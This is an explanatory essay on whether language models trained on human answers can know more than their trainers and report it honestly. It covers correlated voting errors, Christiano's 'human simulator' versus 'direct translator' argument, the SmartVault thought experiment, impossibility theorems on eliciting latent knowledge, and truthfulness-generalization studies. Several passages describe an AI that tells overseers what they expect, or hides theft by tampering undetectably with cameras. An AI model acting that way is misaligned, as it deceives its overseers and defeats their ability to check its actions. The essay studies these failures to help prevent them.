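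Abreu and colleagues argue that a model will learn to combine facts when this is simpler than memorising every combination. In their analysis, a learner that prefers simple solutions will do this if the number of two-step training examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a constant. Here there were 80,000 two-step examples and about 54,500 single facts, so such a learner should have combined facts unless the constant was above about 25,500. The low score suggests that the analysis leaves out something that makes combining facts hard for real models.

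### When people share the same error

Independent errors cancel out, but shared errors do not. Suppose every question has two possible answers. On a fraction *a* of the questions, 60% of people are right, and on the rest only 40% are. A system that samples answers as often as people give them has an accuracy of

$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$$

A system that always gives the most common answer is right on every question of the first kind and wrong on every question of the second, so its accuracy is *a*. Voting is better only when *a* > 0.4 + 0.2*a*, or *a* > 0.5.

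| Share of questions that most people get right | Sampling like people | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 56% | 80% |
| 100% | 60% | 100% |

If everyone has the same chance of being right on each question, the middle column is also each individual's score. At 80%, the vote beats every person by 24 points, and at 30% it scores 16 points lower than each of them. The majority is probably right on most ordinary trivia questions, but it may not be on questions chosen because people get them wrong, as in TruthfulQA.

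Voting by lowering the temperature also makes the system certain to repeat any misconception that most people share. If 60% of people give the same false answer to a question, a system that samples gives that answer 60% of the time, and a system that votes gives it every time. Someone who asked the sampling system twice might get two different answers and decide to check, but the voting system would repeat the same mistake.

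The threshold of one half applies only when there are two possible answers. If 40% of people are right and the other 60% divide equally among three wrong answers, the right answer wins by 40% to 20%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves the general rule for a model that answers a question many times and returns its most frequent answer. As the number of attempts grows, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is correct. On any other question, more attempts make a wrong answer more certain to win. An ideal imitator's most probable answer is the most common answer among the people it imitates, so the same limit applies to a vote among people.

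Bay and Yearick measured the effect in published records of a small Llama model that had attempted 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times each. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time, while the most frequent answer was right on 45% of the problems. The model solved only 20% of the problems in more than half its attempts, so in over half of that 45%, right answers were in the minority but wrong ones were scattered. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so on 43% the model produced the right answer but it was not the most frequent.

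In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in some training sets and all followed the same false rule in others. In either case, a model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half the probability.

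A model of 86 million parameters trained on random errors assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, measured against every error the generator could have produced. A model of the same size trained on the consistent false rule assigned it 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. When the models wrote their own solutions, always choosing the most probable next character, they solved 52.8% of new problems after training on random errors and 35.5% after training on the false rule.

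The false rule did better still when it was more common than the truth. When 60% of the solutions followed it, the model preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons, and when 80% did, it preferred the false solution in 90%. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that France always became Japan, and again found no preference for the true version. This is one author's work on small models, and training did shift the model away from one false rule of a different design and toward the truth. Even so, a consistent false rule is a reasonable stand-in for a shared misconception, and in most of these tests training did nothing to remove it.

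### Voting among language models

Several groups in 2026 tested voting on questions in ordinary language. The voters were language models, not the people who wrote the training text, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether a model can beat its answerers. They also show how often errors cancel out in practice.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) asked five models questions with two possible answers, covering general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and forecasts of events after the models' training. They asked each model every question 25 times, and tried voting within each model and across all five. No way of combining the answers was consistently more accurate than a single answer. On the forecasts, every method did about as well as chance.

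One of these methods was designed to find the correct answer when only a minority of voters choose it. Voters also predict how the vote will go, and the method selects the answer that gets more votes than they predicted. This works if some voters know the correct answer and expect to be outvoted. On the expert questions, choosing the opposite of the method's answer was right 80% of the time. On the other questions, the opposite answer did about as well as chance, so reversing the method is not a general solution.

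Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute voting's failure to correlated errors, and not all of the correlation comes from shared knowledge. When they showed models random strings of characters and made them pick A, B, C or D, some pairs of models agreed more often than chance would explain, with correlations of up to 0.35. Questions with two answers are in one respect unfavourable for voting, because everyone who is wrong gives the same wrong answer, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard them as the most favourable case. This may be why voting failed here but raised accuracy from 27% to 45% on Bay and Yearick's mathematics problems, where wrong answers could differ.

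Having more options does not help if the voters all choose the same wrong one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The vote failed as the worked example predicts, except that here one model beat the group.

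Statisticians have a standard formula for how much information correlated voters provide. If the average correlation between the errors of *n* voters is *ρ*, together they provide as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges of other systems' answers, and found an average correlation of 0.21. This makes the ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never make them worth more than 1/0.21, or about five. The formula describes how precisely a group's votes estimate something, and it does not say which answer will win a particular vote.

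Human answerers may be more varied than these models, which learned from overlapping text. But people also learn from one another and from the same newspapers and schoolbooks. None of these studies measured how strongly the errors of the people behind a training set are correlated, which one would need to know to predict whether a model of those people will beat them.

### Questions that everyone gets wrong

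If every answerer gets a question wrong, the correct answer can't be the most common one, so lowering the temperature can't produce it. Selection can't produce it either, because no answerer knows the answer. Zhang and colleagues accept this limit and write that their results offer no evidence that a model could produce new solutions that a human expert could not.

Of the three routes, only combining facts could help. Suppose some residents know that the bridge closes on Sundays, and others know that the last bus crosses it. Nobody has put the two facts together, so everyone writes that the last bus runs on Sundays. A model trained on what they wrote has the information it needs to work out that the bus doesn't run that day.

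The experiment on two-step facts shows that a model can sometimes answer a question that nobody has answered. Its training text contained no answers to the test questions, and the experts in that part of the study wrote nothing false. The residents, however, have answered the question about Sundays, so the experiment does not show that the model would answer it correctly. The loss rewards the model for predicting the residents' answer. To give the correct one, the model would have to output its own conclusion instead, and nothing in imitation training encourages that. Abreu and colleagues also note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

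When nobody can check the answer, a vote might still be right if people's errors are scattered and enough people have some relevant knowledge. But the votes alone do not show whether these conditions hold. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues point out that when errors are correlated, no rule based only on the voters' own answers and confidence can reliably distinguish a correct unanimous answer from a wrong one.

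## The case that a capable system will predict the answerer

A vote among people can only produce an answer that one of them gave. A capable system may have information that none of them has, and developers would like it to use that information in its answers. In 2021 Christiano argued that training on questions people answer reliably does not ensure that it will, because a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say, fits those answers as well as a direct translator, which reports the system's own information. He added that training might produce the human simulator because it may be simpler and because it fits the data better whenever people make predictable mistakes.

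### Two policies that fit the same answers

Christiano's example is a system that receives video of the past few days and answers questions about what happens next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Trainers build the data from old recordings. They give the system the video up to some moment, ask people what happened after it, and keep only the questions people can answer reliably.

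A system that does this well needs a world-model, an internal picture of what is going on and how one event leads to another. The direct translator finds the part of the world-model relevant to the question and puts it into words. The human simulator uses the same world-model to predict which answer people would write down. If Alice takes the train and people can see that she did, both answer yes when asked whether she took it.

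Suppose someone is going to blackmail Alice tomorrow and hide it well, and the world-model can predict this. If Alice's sister asks the system about blackmail, the direct translator answers that Alice will be blackmailed, but the human simulator answers that nothing is wrong, because a person who checked the recordings afterwards would find no sign of blackmail.

Trainers might try to prevent this by adding cases of blackmail to the data and labelling them with special care. Christiano objects that the system can learn to predict whatever process produces the labels, including the special care. Trainers cannot supply correctly labelled examples of that process going wrong, because if they had the right answer, the process would have worked.

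A human simulator gives the answers that score well in training, which are true on the training questions. It need not be trying to deceive anyone. Christiano calls this policy instrumental because it answers well only where doing so lowers the loss.

### Why predicting people may be simpler

When two policies fit the data equally well, which one training produces depends on the method's inductive bias, its tendency to find some solutions rather than others. Christiano treats this bias as a preference for simplicity, measured by the length in bits of a policy's shortest description. Each extra bit halves the probability he gives a policy before seeing any data.

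In his illustration, the world-model takes a trillion bits to describe. The human simulator needs 1,000 more bits, and the direct translator needs 10,000 more. A world-model that predicts everyday events well must already include people, and it also covers the process that produces the training data. The human simulator only has to pick out the answer that ends up in the training set. The direct translator needs rules that connect the world-model to the many words in a language, such as "train" and "blackmail".

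Let *K*<sub>T</sub> and *K*<sub>H</sub> be the number of bits that describe the direct translator and the human simulator, and let *D* be the training data. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after training:

$$\log_2 \frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(H \mid D)} = (K_H - K_T) + \log_2 \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid H)}$$

In Christiano's illustration, the first term is −9,000, which makes the human simulator 2<sup>9,000</sup> times as probable as the direct translator. The second term measures how much better the direct translator fits the data. It is zero if both policies fit equally well, and it stays zero however many questions of the same kind the trainers add.

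Christiano chose these figures to make the argument concrete, and nobody has measured the real ones. Developers also train networks with gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss, rather than by searching for the shortest description. Christiano assumes, as an approximation, that gradient descent favours solutions close to the network's starting point, which are not necessarily those with the shortest descriptions. The illustration therefore shows how a bias towards the human simulator could arise, but gives little idea of how strong it is in practice.

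### Why mistakes favour the human simulator

The second reason applies even if the direct translator is simpler. Suppose people count the chairs in a room and miss one behind a cupboard, so the label is one too low. A system whose world-model includes the hidden chair is penalized for reporting it. A human simulator matches the label because it predicts the miscount.

Mistakes have this effect only if the system can predict them. If the system has no information about the hidden chair either, both policies give the same wrong count. If people miscount at random, the human simulator cannot predict when they will do so. As systems become more capable, they can predict more of people's mistakes, so the same labels favour the human simulator more strongly.

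Predictable mistakes in the training answers can cancel the advantage of a simpler direct translator. In a reversed version of Christiano's illustration, the direct translator is simpler by 9,000 bits. If the direct translator gives the written answer a probability of 1/32 on each predictable mistake, and the human simulator gives that answer a probability close to 1, each mistake reduces this advantage by five bits, and 1,800 mistakes cancel it. If people make one such mistake in every thousand answers, this takes 1.8 million answers. Christiano concludes that trainers who keep collecting data, and sometimes make mistakes without correcting for them, will end up with the human simulator however good the inductive bias is.

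Christiano and colleagues later gave this reason less weight. They argue that if training favoured the direct translator when the labels were perfect, it would still do so if the labels contained few enough mistakes. Trainers would then need to keep the error rate below that threshold, and the researchers think that even one mistake in a billion may be achievable with enough care. They contrast this with the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects trouble from sufficiently powerful systems because the best predictor of the labels will always model the person who gives them. The two positions differ on whether trainers can remove every mistake that a very capable system could predict, and experiments on weaker systems cannot settle that.

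### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues describe an imaginary security system called the SmartVault to show how a human simulator could do harm even with perfect labels. An AI operates the vault's locks, sensors and other devices to protect a diamond. The AI's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the AI searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve.

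People can't follow many of the possible action sequences because they are too complicated, so they have to judge them by the footage. A sequence that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake looks as good as one that keeps the diamond safe, and so does one that makes the camera show a diamond whatever happens in the room. The trainers therefore add a reporter, a second part of the network that has access to the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

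Developers train the reporter on episodes in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. The weak AI may tamper with a sensor, but only in ways that people easily notice. The developers hope that the reporter will keep answering correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a set of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate probabilities for the rest. The predictor's net contains the earlier footage, the actions, the later footage and many variables in between, such as the voltage on a wire or the position of the diamond. The predictor fills in the earlier footage and the actions and infers everything else, including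 any tampering that affects the later footage.

The people have a different net. They infer the values of its variables from the earlier footage, the actions and the later footage, and use those values to answer questions.

A direct translator calculates the people's variables from the predictor's. For example, the predictor may have a variable for what is at each point in space, while people have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator looks up where the diamond is in the predictor's net and picks the value that covers that place. A human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor's net, then repeats the people's inference to work out what they would believe if they saw that footage.

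The two reporters answer as follows when someone asks whether the diamond is in the room:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The robber hides the theft behind a fake screen, which tears | A torn picture of the diamond | No | No |
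| The robber takes the diamond after tampering with the camera undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |

Only the last case, undetectable tampering, distinguishes the two reporters, and the trainers cannot include it because they would label it wrongly. The stronger AI may also actively produce this case, because it searches for actions that lead to approval. If the reporter is a human simulator, undetectable tampering produces both good footage and a reassuring answer, so a rare failure of the reporter could become common.

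A real network would be far messier than a Bayes net, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a training method which works on messy networks should also work on simple ones, and that real networks probably do something like this inference some of the time. They reject a training method if they can describe any possible case in which it fails, however unlikely. They count a case as a failure only if the system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and has the information that shows the answer is wrong.

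The researchers use the SmartVault to argue that training could produce a human simulator, but they do not claim that it usually would. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would most naturally answer by direct translation, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening. They write that it is "not obvious" whether gradient descent would find a direct translator or a human simulator.

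### When the system's concepts do not match people's

In the SmartVault, which reporter is simpler depends on the size of the predictor's net. A human simulator has to contain the people's net and a method of inference, and these stay the same size however large the predictor becomes. A direct translator has to map each human concept to the predictor's variables. If the predictor's net is small, this mapping may take much less space than a model of human reasoning, which would make the direct translator simpler.

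A larger predictor may describe the world in terms further from everyday ones. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the translation from its terms to people is fairly short. It gets longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer again for atoms or physical fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to its length, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator may be simpler than the translation.

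This version of the argument does not need Christiano's earlier assumption that the world-model already includes people. Even if the predictor had never modelled a person, its reporter could learn to do so. The researchers prefer this version because it applies to systems in any field. They also doubt that preventing the reporter from reusing the predictor's model of people would solve the problem, since the reporter could learn its own.

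An example based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules, makes the comparison more exact. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in the example see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think of the world as objects that stay still, flicker or move. A direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so doubling the number of cells in the patterns about doubles what it must store. A human simulator needs only the people's rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the objects contain enough cells, the human simulator is simpler.

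Researchers call such a difference in concepts an ontology mismatch. Christiano wrote down the two policies for this case in 2021. Let *ω* be the camera footage, *s* a description of events in human terms, and *s*′ a description in the system's terms. *P* and *P*′ are the probabilities that the person and the system give to these descriptions, and *c* converts the system's descriptions into human ones. If Answer(*q*, ·) gives the answer to question *q* from a set of such probabilities, then

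$$\text{Direct translator:}\quad \text{Answer}\big(q,\; c(P'(s' \mid \omega))\big)$$

$$\text{Human simulator:}\quad \text{Answer}\big(q,\; P(s \mid \omega)\big)$$

Suppose a hacker makes the camera show a cat in an empty room, and the system detects the tampering. The direct translator converts "the camera shows a false picture of a cat" into human terms and says that there is no cat. The human simulator interprets the footage as a person would and says that there is a cat.

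A description of the direct translator has to specify *c*, while a description of the human simulator has to specify the person's model of the world. Christiano suspects that *c* is often the more complicated of the two, but says he is not very confident and that the argument feels shaky. One reason for doubt is that a good conversion might reveal most of the person's model, which would make the two descriptions similar in length.

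A mismatch also makes it less clear what an honest answer would be. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that attributes flu to viruses and people who attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers would want the system to say there was miasma, because something real caused the pattern that people use the word to explain. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, people might still blame miasma, but the researchers would want the system to say there was none. A human simulator would blame miasma both times. The researchers would not count even this as a clear failure, because the idea of miasma is too vague to determine the right answer.

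Some of the system's information may not correspond to any human concept. If people had no concept of bacteria, a translation into human terms would leave the bacteria out, and the illness they cause would look like chance. Christiano considers whether such omissions could be dangerous. For example, people might ask whether they are in control of events while machines too small for them to know about are influencing their decisions. He tentatively thinks this is not a fundamental problem, because events that people cannot understand matter only if they have consequences that people do understand, and people can ask about those consequences.

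Christiano and colleagues worry most about systems whose internal steps a person would not recognise as concepts. They noted in 2021 that researchers could recognise some, but not much, of the structure inside large language models. They thought the models might mostly use human concepts that researchers had not yet found, in which case translation could be short. How far the simplicity argument applies to real systems depends largely on whether they mostly use human concepts.

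### The argument as a theorem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns much of this argument into definitions and proofs. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added variables for an agent's decisions and reward. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Whether the sun was shining affects all three measurements, but nobody recorded it, so sunshine is latent (unobserved) for the developers. They can reward the AI for stating the temperature correctly, but their reward cannot depend directly on sunshine. A system may still infer such a variable better than people can. For instance, a drone's operators may receive the same laser measurements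 as the drone but be unable to interpret them.

Friedl and colleagues call an agent robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward after any change in the environment's probabilities. Suppose the wind gauge jams at zero and the agent learns of this. If its reward depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the gauge and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

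As before, an answer is truthful if it matches the facts. An answer *y* to a question about a variable *Y* is honest if *y* is at least as probable as any other value in the agent's own model *M*<sup>A</sup>, given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; \Pr_{M^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid \text{observations}) \quad \text{for every } \hat{y}$$

This definition covers the agent's best guess but not its confidence, so an agent that thinks there is a 51% chance the sun was shining is honest if it simply says that the sun was shining.

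An honest answer can be false because the answerer lacks information or has a false model of the situation. The researchers illustrate this with two honest football referees. The first relies on assistants who are right 99% of the time, and repeats a call that happens to be wrong. The second has assistants who are always right, but overrules them because he wrongly believes they have taken bribes.

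Theorem 4.1 concerns agents with neither problem. If the agent's observations settle the answer, and the agent is capable enough, its best guess is always correct, so honest and truthful answers are the same. The proof relies on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, that an agent which does nearly as well as possible under every change must have learned a nearly correct causal model. Let *δ* be an upper limit on the expected reward that the agent forgoes compared with the best policy. The probability that it gives to the true answer *y*\* is then

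$$\Pr_{M^A}(Y = y^* \mid \text{observations}) \;\ge\; 1 - C\delta$$

where *C* is a constant that depends on the environment. Once *Cδ* is below one half, the true answer is the agent's best guess. For such agents, a reward for true answers is also a reward for honest ones. Developers can only give that reward when they know which answers are true.

**When the evaluator makes mistakes.** The next two theorems add an evaluator, which is a person or mechanism that judges the answers. The agent receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer. If the evaluator is a person, the agent is a human simulator.

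An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, for some question in training, the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the evaluator will think. If the evaluator makes such mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest by Theorem 5.1, because it gives the evaluator's answer where its own best guess is different.

In the researchers' example, the evaluator is an engineer who labels programs as correct or faulty. If she mislabels one program in ten at random, her most likely label for any program is still the right one, so an agent that predicts it is also right. But if she always overlooks a certain kind of timing fault, her most likely label for programs with that fault is "correct", and an honest agent loses reward on every one of them. Random mistakes do more harm in pure imitation training, where the best imitator would give the wrong label a 10% probability.

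Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no errors in training but would make one in some situation outside it. For example, the engineer might judge every program in the training set correctly but miss subtle faults that an attacker could hide in new programs. If the training method does not favor one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

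The proof compares an agent whose goal is to give the most probable answer with one whose goal is to give the evaluator's answer. As long as the evaluator makes no mistakes, both agents give the same answers, so both earn full reward in training. Their answers diverge when the evaluator is wrong, which happens only after training. This is Christiano's point about questions that people answer reliably, with the conditions stated explicitly.

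### How much the theorems establish

The word "impossibility" in the title means that Theorem 5.2 rules out a guarantee based on the agent's answers alone. The theorem gives no probability that training will produce an evaluation simulator, and the same reasoning shows that training may produce an honest agent. One of the theorem's conditions is hard to avoid, since every evaluator would be wrong in some situation.

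The most important condition is indifference. Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if it may produce either "for all the developers know". Even a strongly biased method therefore counts as indifferent if nobody has identified its bias. Gradient descent finds some solutions much more easily than others, and if it strongly favoured direct translation, it might produce honest systems every time. Developers would still have no guarantee of this, and the theorem would still apply, unless they had good reason to believe that the bias was towards honest agents.

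In Christiano's simplicity argument, the direction of the preference depends on whether the predictor is small or large. Language models first learn to predict what people write, so they already have much of what a human simulator needs. But their training text also includes many accounts of people being wrong, so they may have learned to distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Theorem 5.2 is consistent with the hope that honest answering carries over from checkable questions to the rest.

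Theorem 5.1 has a stronger conclusion, but it follows closely from its assumptions. If an agent earns the highest possible reward for matching the evaluator, it must match the evaluator. Real systems fall short of that reward. If learnable mistakes are rare, an honest system loses little reward by not copying them, and training may never remove that loss. Even an agent that earns the highest reward throughout training could treat the evaluator's known mistakes as exceptions and answer honestly elsewhere. It must give the evaluator's answer everywhere only if it earns the highest reward in every situation.

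Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the agent's answers affect only its reward. This assumption fits a weather reporter better than the SmartVault, where the reporter's answers help determine what the AI does next. Theorem 5.2 does not need it.

All three theorems assume that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so they don't cover ontology mismatch. Dropping this assumption would probably not help the developers, because it would make honesty harder to define. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty when they ask what an honest answer would be about something with no counterpart in the agent's model. Giving feedback on more than behaviour could help the developers. A direct translator and a human simulator reach the same answers by different internal steps, so a method that examined those steps might distinguish them. The researchers suggest this as future work.

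The harm a simulator can do also depends on which evaluator it simulates. An agent that predicted a flawless evaluator's judgement would give the same answers as a truthful agent. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026) proposes using this equivalence.

The 2026 proposal is to train a language model under oversight of varying quality, so that when deployed it uses its own knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would say. The model has to extrapolate from the evaluators it was trained with to the ideal one, and on questions that none of those evaluators can judge, the trainers have no labels to check whether it extrapolated correctly.

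## The case that honest answering carries over from checkable questions

Optimists expect a system trained on checkable questions to keep answering correctly when nobody can check its answers. They argue that a language model already represents what is true before anyone trains it to answer questions, because this helps it predict what people write. A few reliable answers may then be enough to train it to give true answers.

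### Why predicting many writers might require the truth

Suppose a model learns to predict everything that the people of a town write, from diaries to council minutes. The writers disagree about many things, but they all lived through the same flood. The model could store each writer's beliefs separately, but it would need less space if it stored what happened once, used that to predict every writer, and kept a separate note of each writer's errors.

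The argument is weaker for errors that many people share, because knowing a popular myth also helps a model predict what many people write. Krestnikov's small models showed no preference for the truth when the false solutions all followed one rule. To learn which of two common claims is true, a model needs some sign of which writers are reliable.

If the model does represent the truth internally, a few examples might be enough to teach it to report the truth. Suppose a model is equally likely to learn any of 1,000 ways of answering, such as giving the true answer, the longest answer or the most cheerful one. If each reliable answer rules out half of those that remain, ten answers leave about one, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. But no number of reliable answers can separate a direct translator from a human simulator, so the optimists' case also depends on the model being more likely to learn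 to give the true answer than the expected one.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason to think that honest answering might carry over from questions people can check to ones they can't. A model that can write complicated code should also have a good idea of whether the code does what the user asked. Its trainers then only have to get it to report that judgement, rather than teach it to judge code.

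### Grouping writers by how truthful they are

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose how a model could learn which writers to trust when no writer is right about everything. Truthful writers may have other things in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. The researchers suggest that the model groups writers by these features, and they call what a group has in common a persona.

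In their account, a persona *λ* determines what kind of writer *θ* is likely, and the writer determines what text *x* is likely:

$$\theta \sim p_{\text{agent}}(\cdot \mid \lambda), \qquad x \sim p_{\text{text}}(\cdot \mid \theta)$$

The model infers the persona from the text. If a writer is careful and correct about vaccines, the model predicts that the same writer will be correct about the climate, even if its training data includes nothing by that writer on the subject.

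Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model infers a persona from a question. They gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained a probe to predict whether its answer would be truthful, using only activations from before it began to answer. The probe's F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases, was about 65%, better than guessing but far from reliable. The researchers think the probe detects the question's style or a false assumption in it, which would fall well short of a general sense of what is true.

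They then fine-tuned Alpaca on answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions and tested it on the remaining 164. They also tested it on 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, after removing any that resembled TruthfulQA. These are the percentages of truthful answers:

| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, judged by a model | TruthfulQA, judged by people | Other misconceptions, judged by people |
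|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

Joshi and colleagues attribute the gain to a general change in how truthful the model is, because learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help answer a question about the climate. The gain remained when they left whole categories of question out of the training data. Training on a fifth of the questions worked as well as training on four fifths, which fits the idea that training mostly brings out something the model already has.

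However, the researchers note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned to say "no" more often. The other collection is a better test. Training on truthful answers raised the score there by only about five percentage points, and each score had a margin of error of more than ten points. Training on untruthful answers lowered the score by too much to be chance. The experiment therefore gives clear evidence that giving false answers carries over outside TruthfulQA, but not that giving true ones does.

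The hypothesis also implies that a model can learn to separate truth from falsehood only if truthful writers have something in common. To test this, Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic equations by invented writers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. If an operator's true meaning was addition and its false meaning was subtraction, a truthful writer would give 5 for 3 and 2, and an untruthful one would give 1.

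In one training set, two writers mostly used the true meanings of all four operators, and a third mostly used the false ones. In the other set, each of the three was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap between their pairs. Both sets also included new writers who used only three of the operators, and the researchers looked at what the model predicted for them on the fourth operator.

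One of these new writers was truthful on all three operators. When the training set contained a truthful group, the model predicted that this writer would also be truthful on the fourth. Without such a group, it predicted the false answer, because the most similar writer in the training data was wrong about that operator.

The model seems to compute both answers before outputting one. Whichever writer it was imitating, one probe recovered the true answer from its activations at least 91% of the time, and another recovered the false answer at least 79% of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation succeeded less than half the time. If large language models work the same way, fine-tuning only has to change which answer they output.

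The task in this experiment was easier than it is in real text, because each equation was labelled with its writer. Even if the hypothesis is right, a truthful persona is still a group of people. The researchers themselves say that a model could not generalise to contexts in which its training text contains no true statements. A system could make all the gains in the table and still be a human simulator if it answered every question as the most reliable writers of its training text would.

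### A test of whether honesty carries over

To test whether a system reports what it knows when its trainers cannot check its answers, researchers can pretend to be unable to check answers that they can check. Christiano proposed such a test in *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021). It uses a model like GPT-3 that has learned to predict both English and French but has seen few translations. People ask the model questions in English about French sentences.

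Suppose the trainers can check answers about grammar against a textbook and answers about word meanings against a dictionary, but can't check answers about tone. The model uses tone to predict what comes next in a French text, so it has some information about tone. The trainers fine-tune it to answer questions about grammar and meaning, then ask it whether a speaker sounds angry.

| | Grammar | Meaning of words | Tone |
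|---|---|---|---|
| Model uses it to predict text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model answers questions about it accurately | Yes, after training | Yes, after training | Unknown |

Training covers five of the six cells, and the experiment tests whether honest answering carries over to the sixth without further training. French speakers can judge the answers about tone, so the researchers can find out what real trainers could not.

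In the discussion of *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, one commenter put the probability of a negative result at more than 80%. The commenter argued that the training data is consistent with complete honesty, with coherent answers that are often wrong, and with every level of accuracy in between. The reply was that coherence is hard to fake, because a system has to understand what words mean to people before it can keep all its answers consistent. If trainers kept adding consistency checks, telling the truth might become the easiest way to pass them.

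The two also disagreed about whether translation, or putting a model's picture of the world into words, is a special case. According to the reply, translation is the same task whatever the subject, so it should generalise better than making good decisions. The commenter expected it to generalise somewhat better but still fall short. The reply also set a very high standard for a method meant to work on systems of any ability, requiring answers that reflect everything the system knows.

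Later tests of whether honesty carries over to unrelated questions have given mixed results. *New paper shows truthfulness and instruction following don't generalize by default* studied reward models, whose scores for answers are used to train other models. Reward models fine-tuned to judge answers to ordinary requests, such as one for a healthy grocery list, did poorly on TruthfulQA. They favoured personas that resemble internet text, so in Joshi and colleagues' terms, the training had not selected the truthful persona.

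*Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* reports a different failure. The researchers trained models on tasks such as guessing whether a writer was male or female, using true final answers in some training sets and false ones in others. They then tested the models on unrelated matters, including subjects that the Chinese state censors, questions with false premises, and flattery. The training changed the models' behaviour in the same way whether the answers were true or false.

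This conflicts with the TruthfulQA experiment, in which true and false answers pushed the model in opposite directions. The choice of questions may explain the difference. Popular myths are typical of a certain kind of writer, so training on them could lead the model to adopt that writer's persona. Wrong guesses about someone's sex are not typical of any particular kind of writer.

*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) gives the optimists more support. It compares ways of making models honest in a range of settings where they state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples that discourage deception was among the best techniques, along with prompts that encourage honesty. General examples can therefore reduce particular lies, but this does not mean that training on them makes a model report everything it knows.

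### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Christiano's test assumes that every answer the trainers give is right. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the training answers contain mistakes. They used a weak model in place of human trainers and a strong model in place of a system that knows more than its trainers.

They first fine-tuned a small model, the supervisor, on correct answers to half of the training questions and had it answer the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers. To see how well the student could have done, they also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct answers, and they call its score the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

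$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

where each term is a model's accuracy. In a small experiment with pictures, the supervisor classified 56.6% correctly, the student 64.2%, and the ceiling was 74.9%. The student gained 7.6 points out of a possible 18.3, so its PGR was 41.5%. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of zero.

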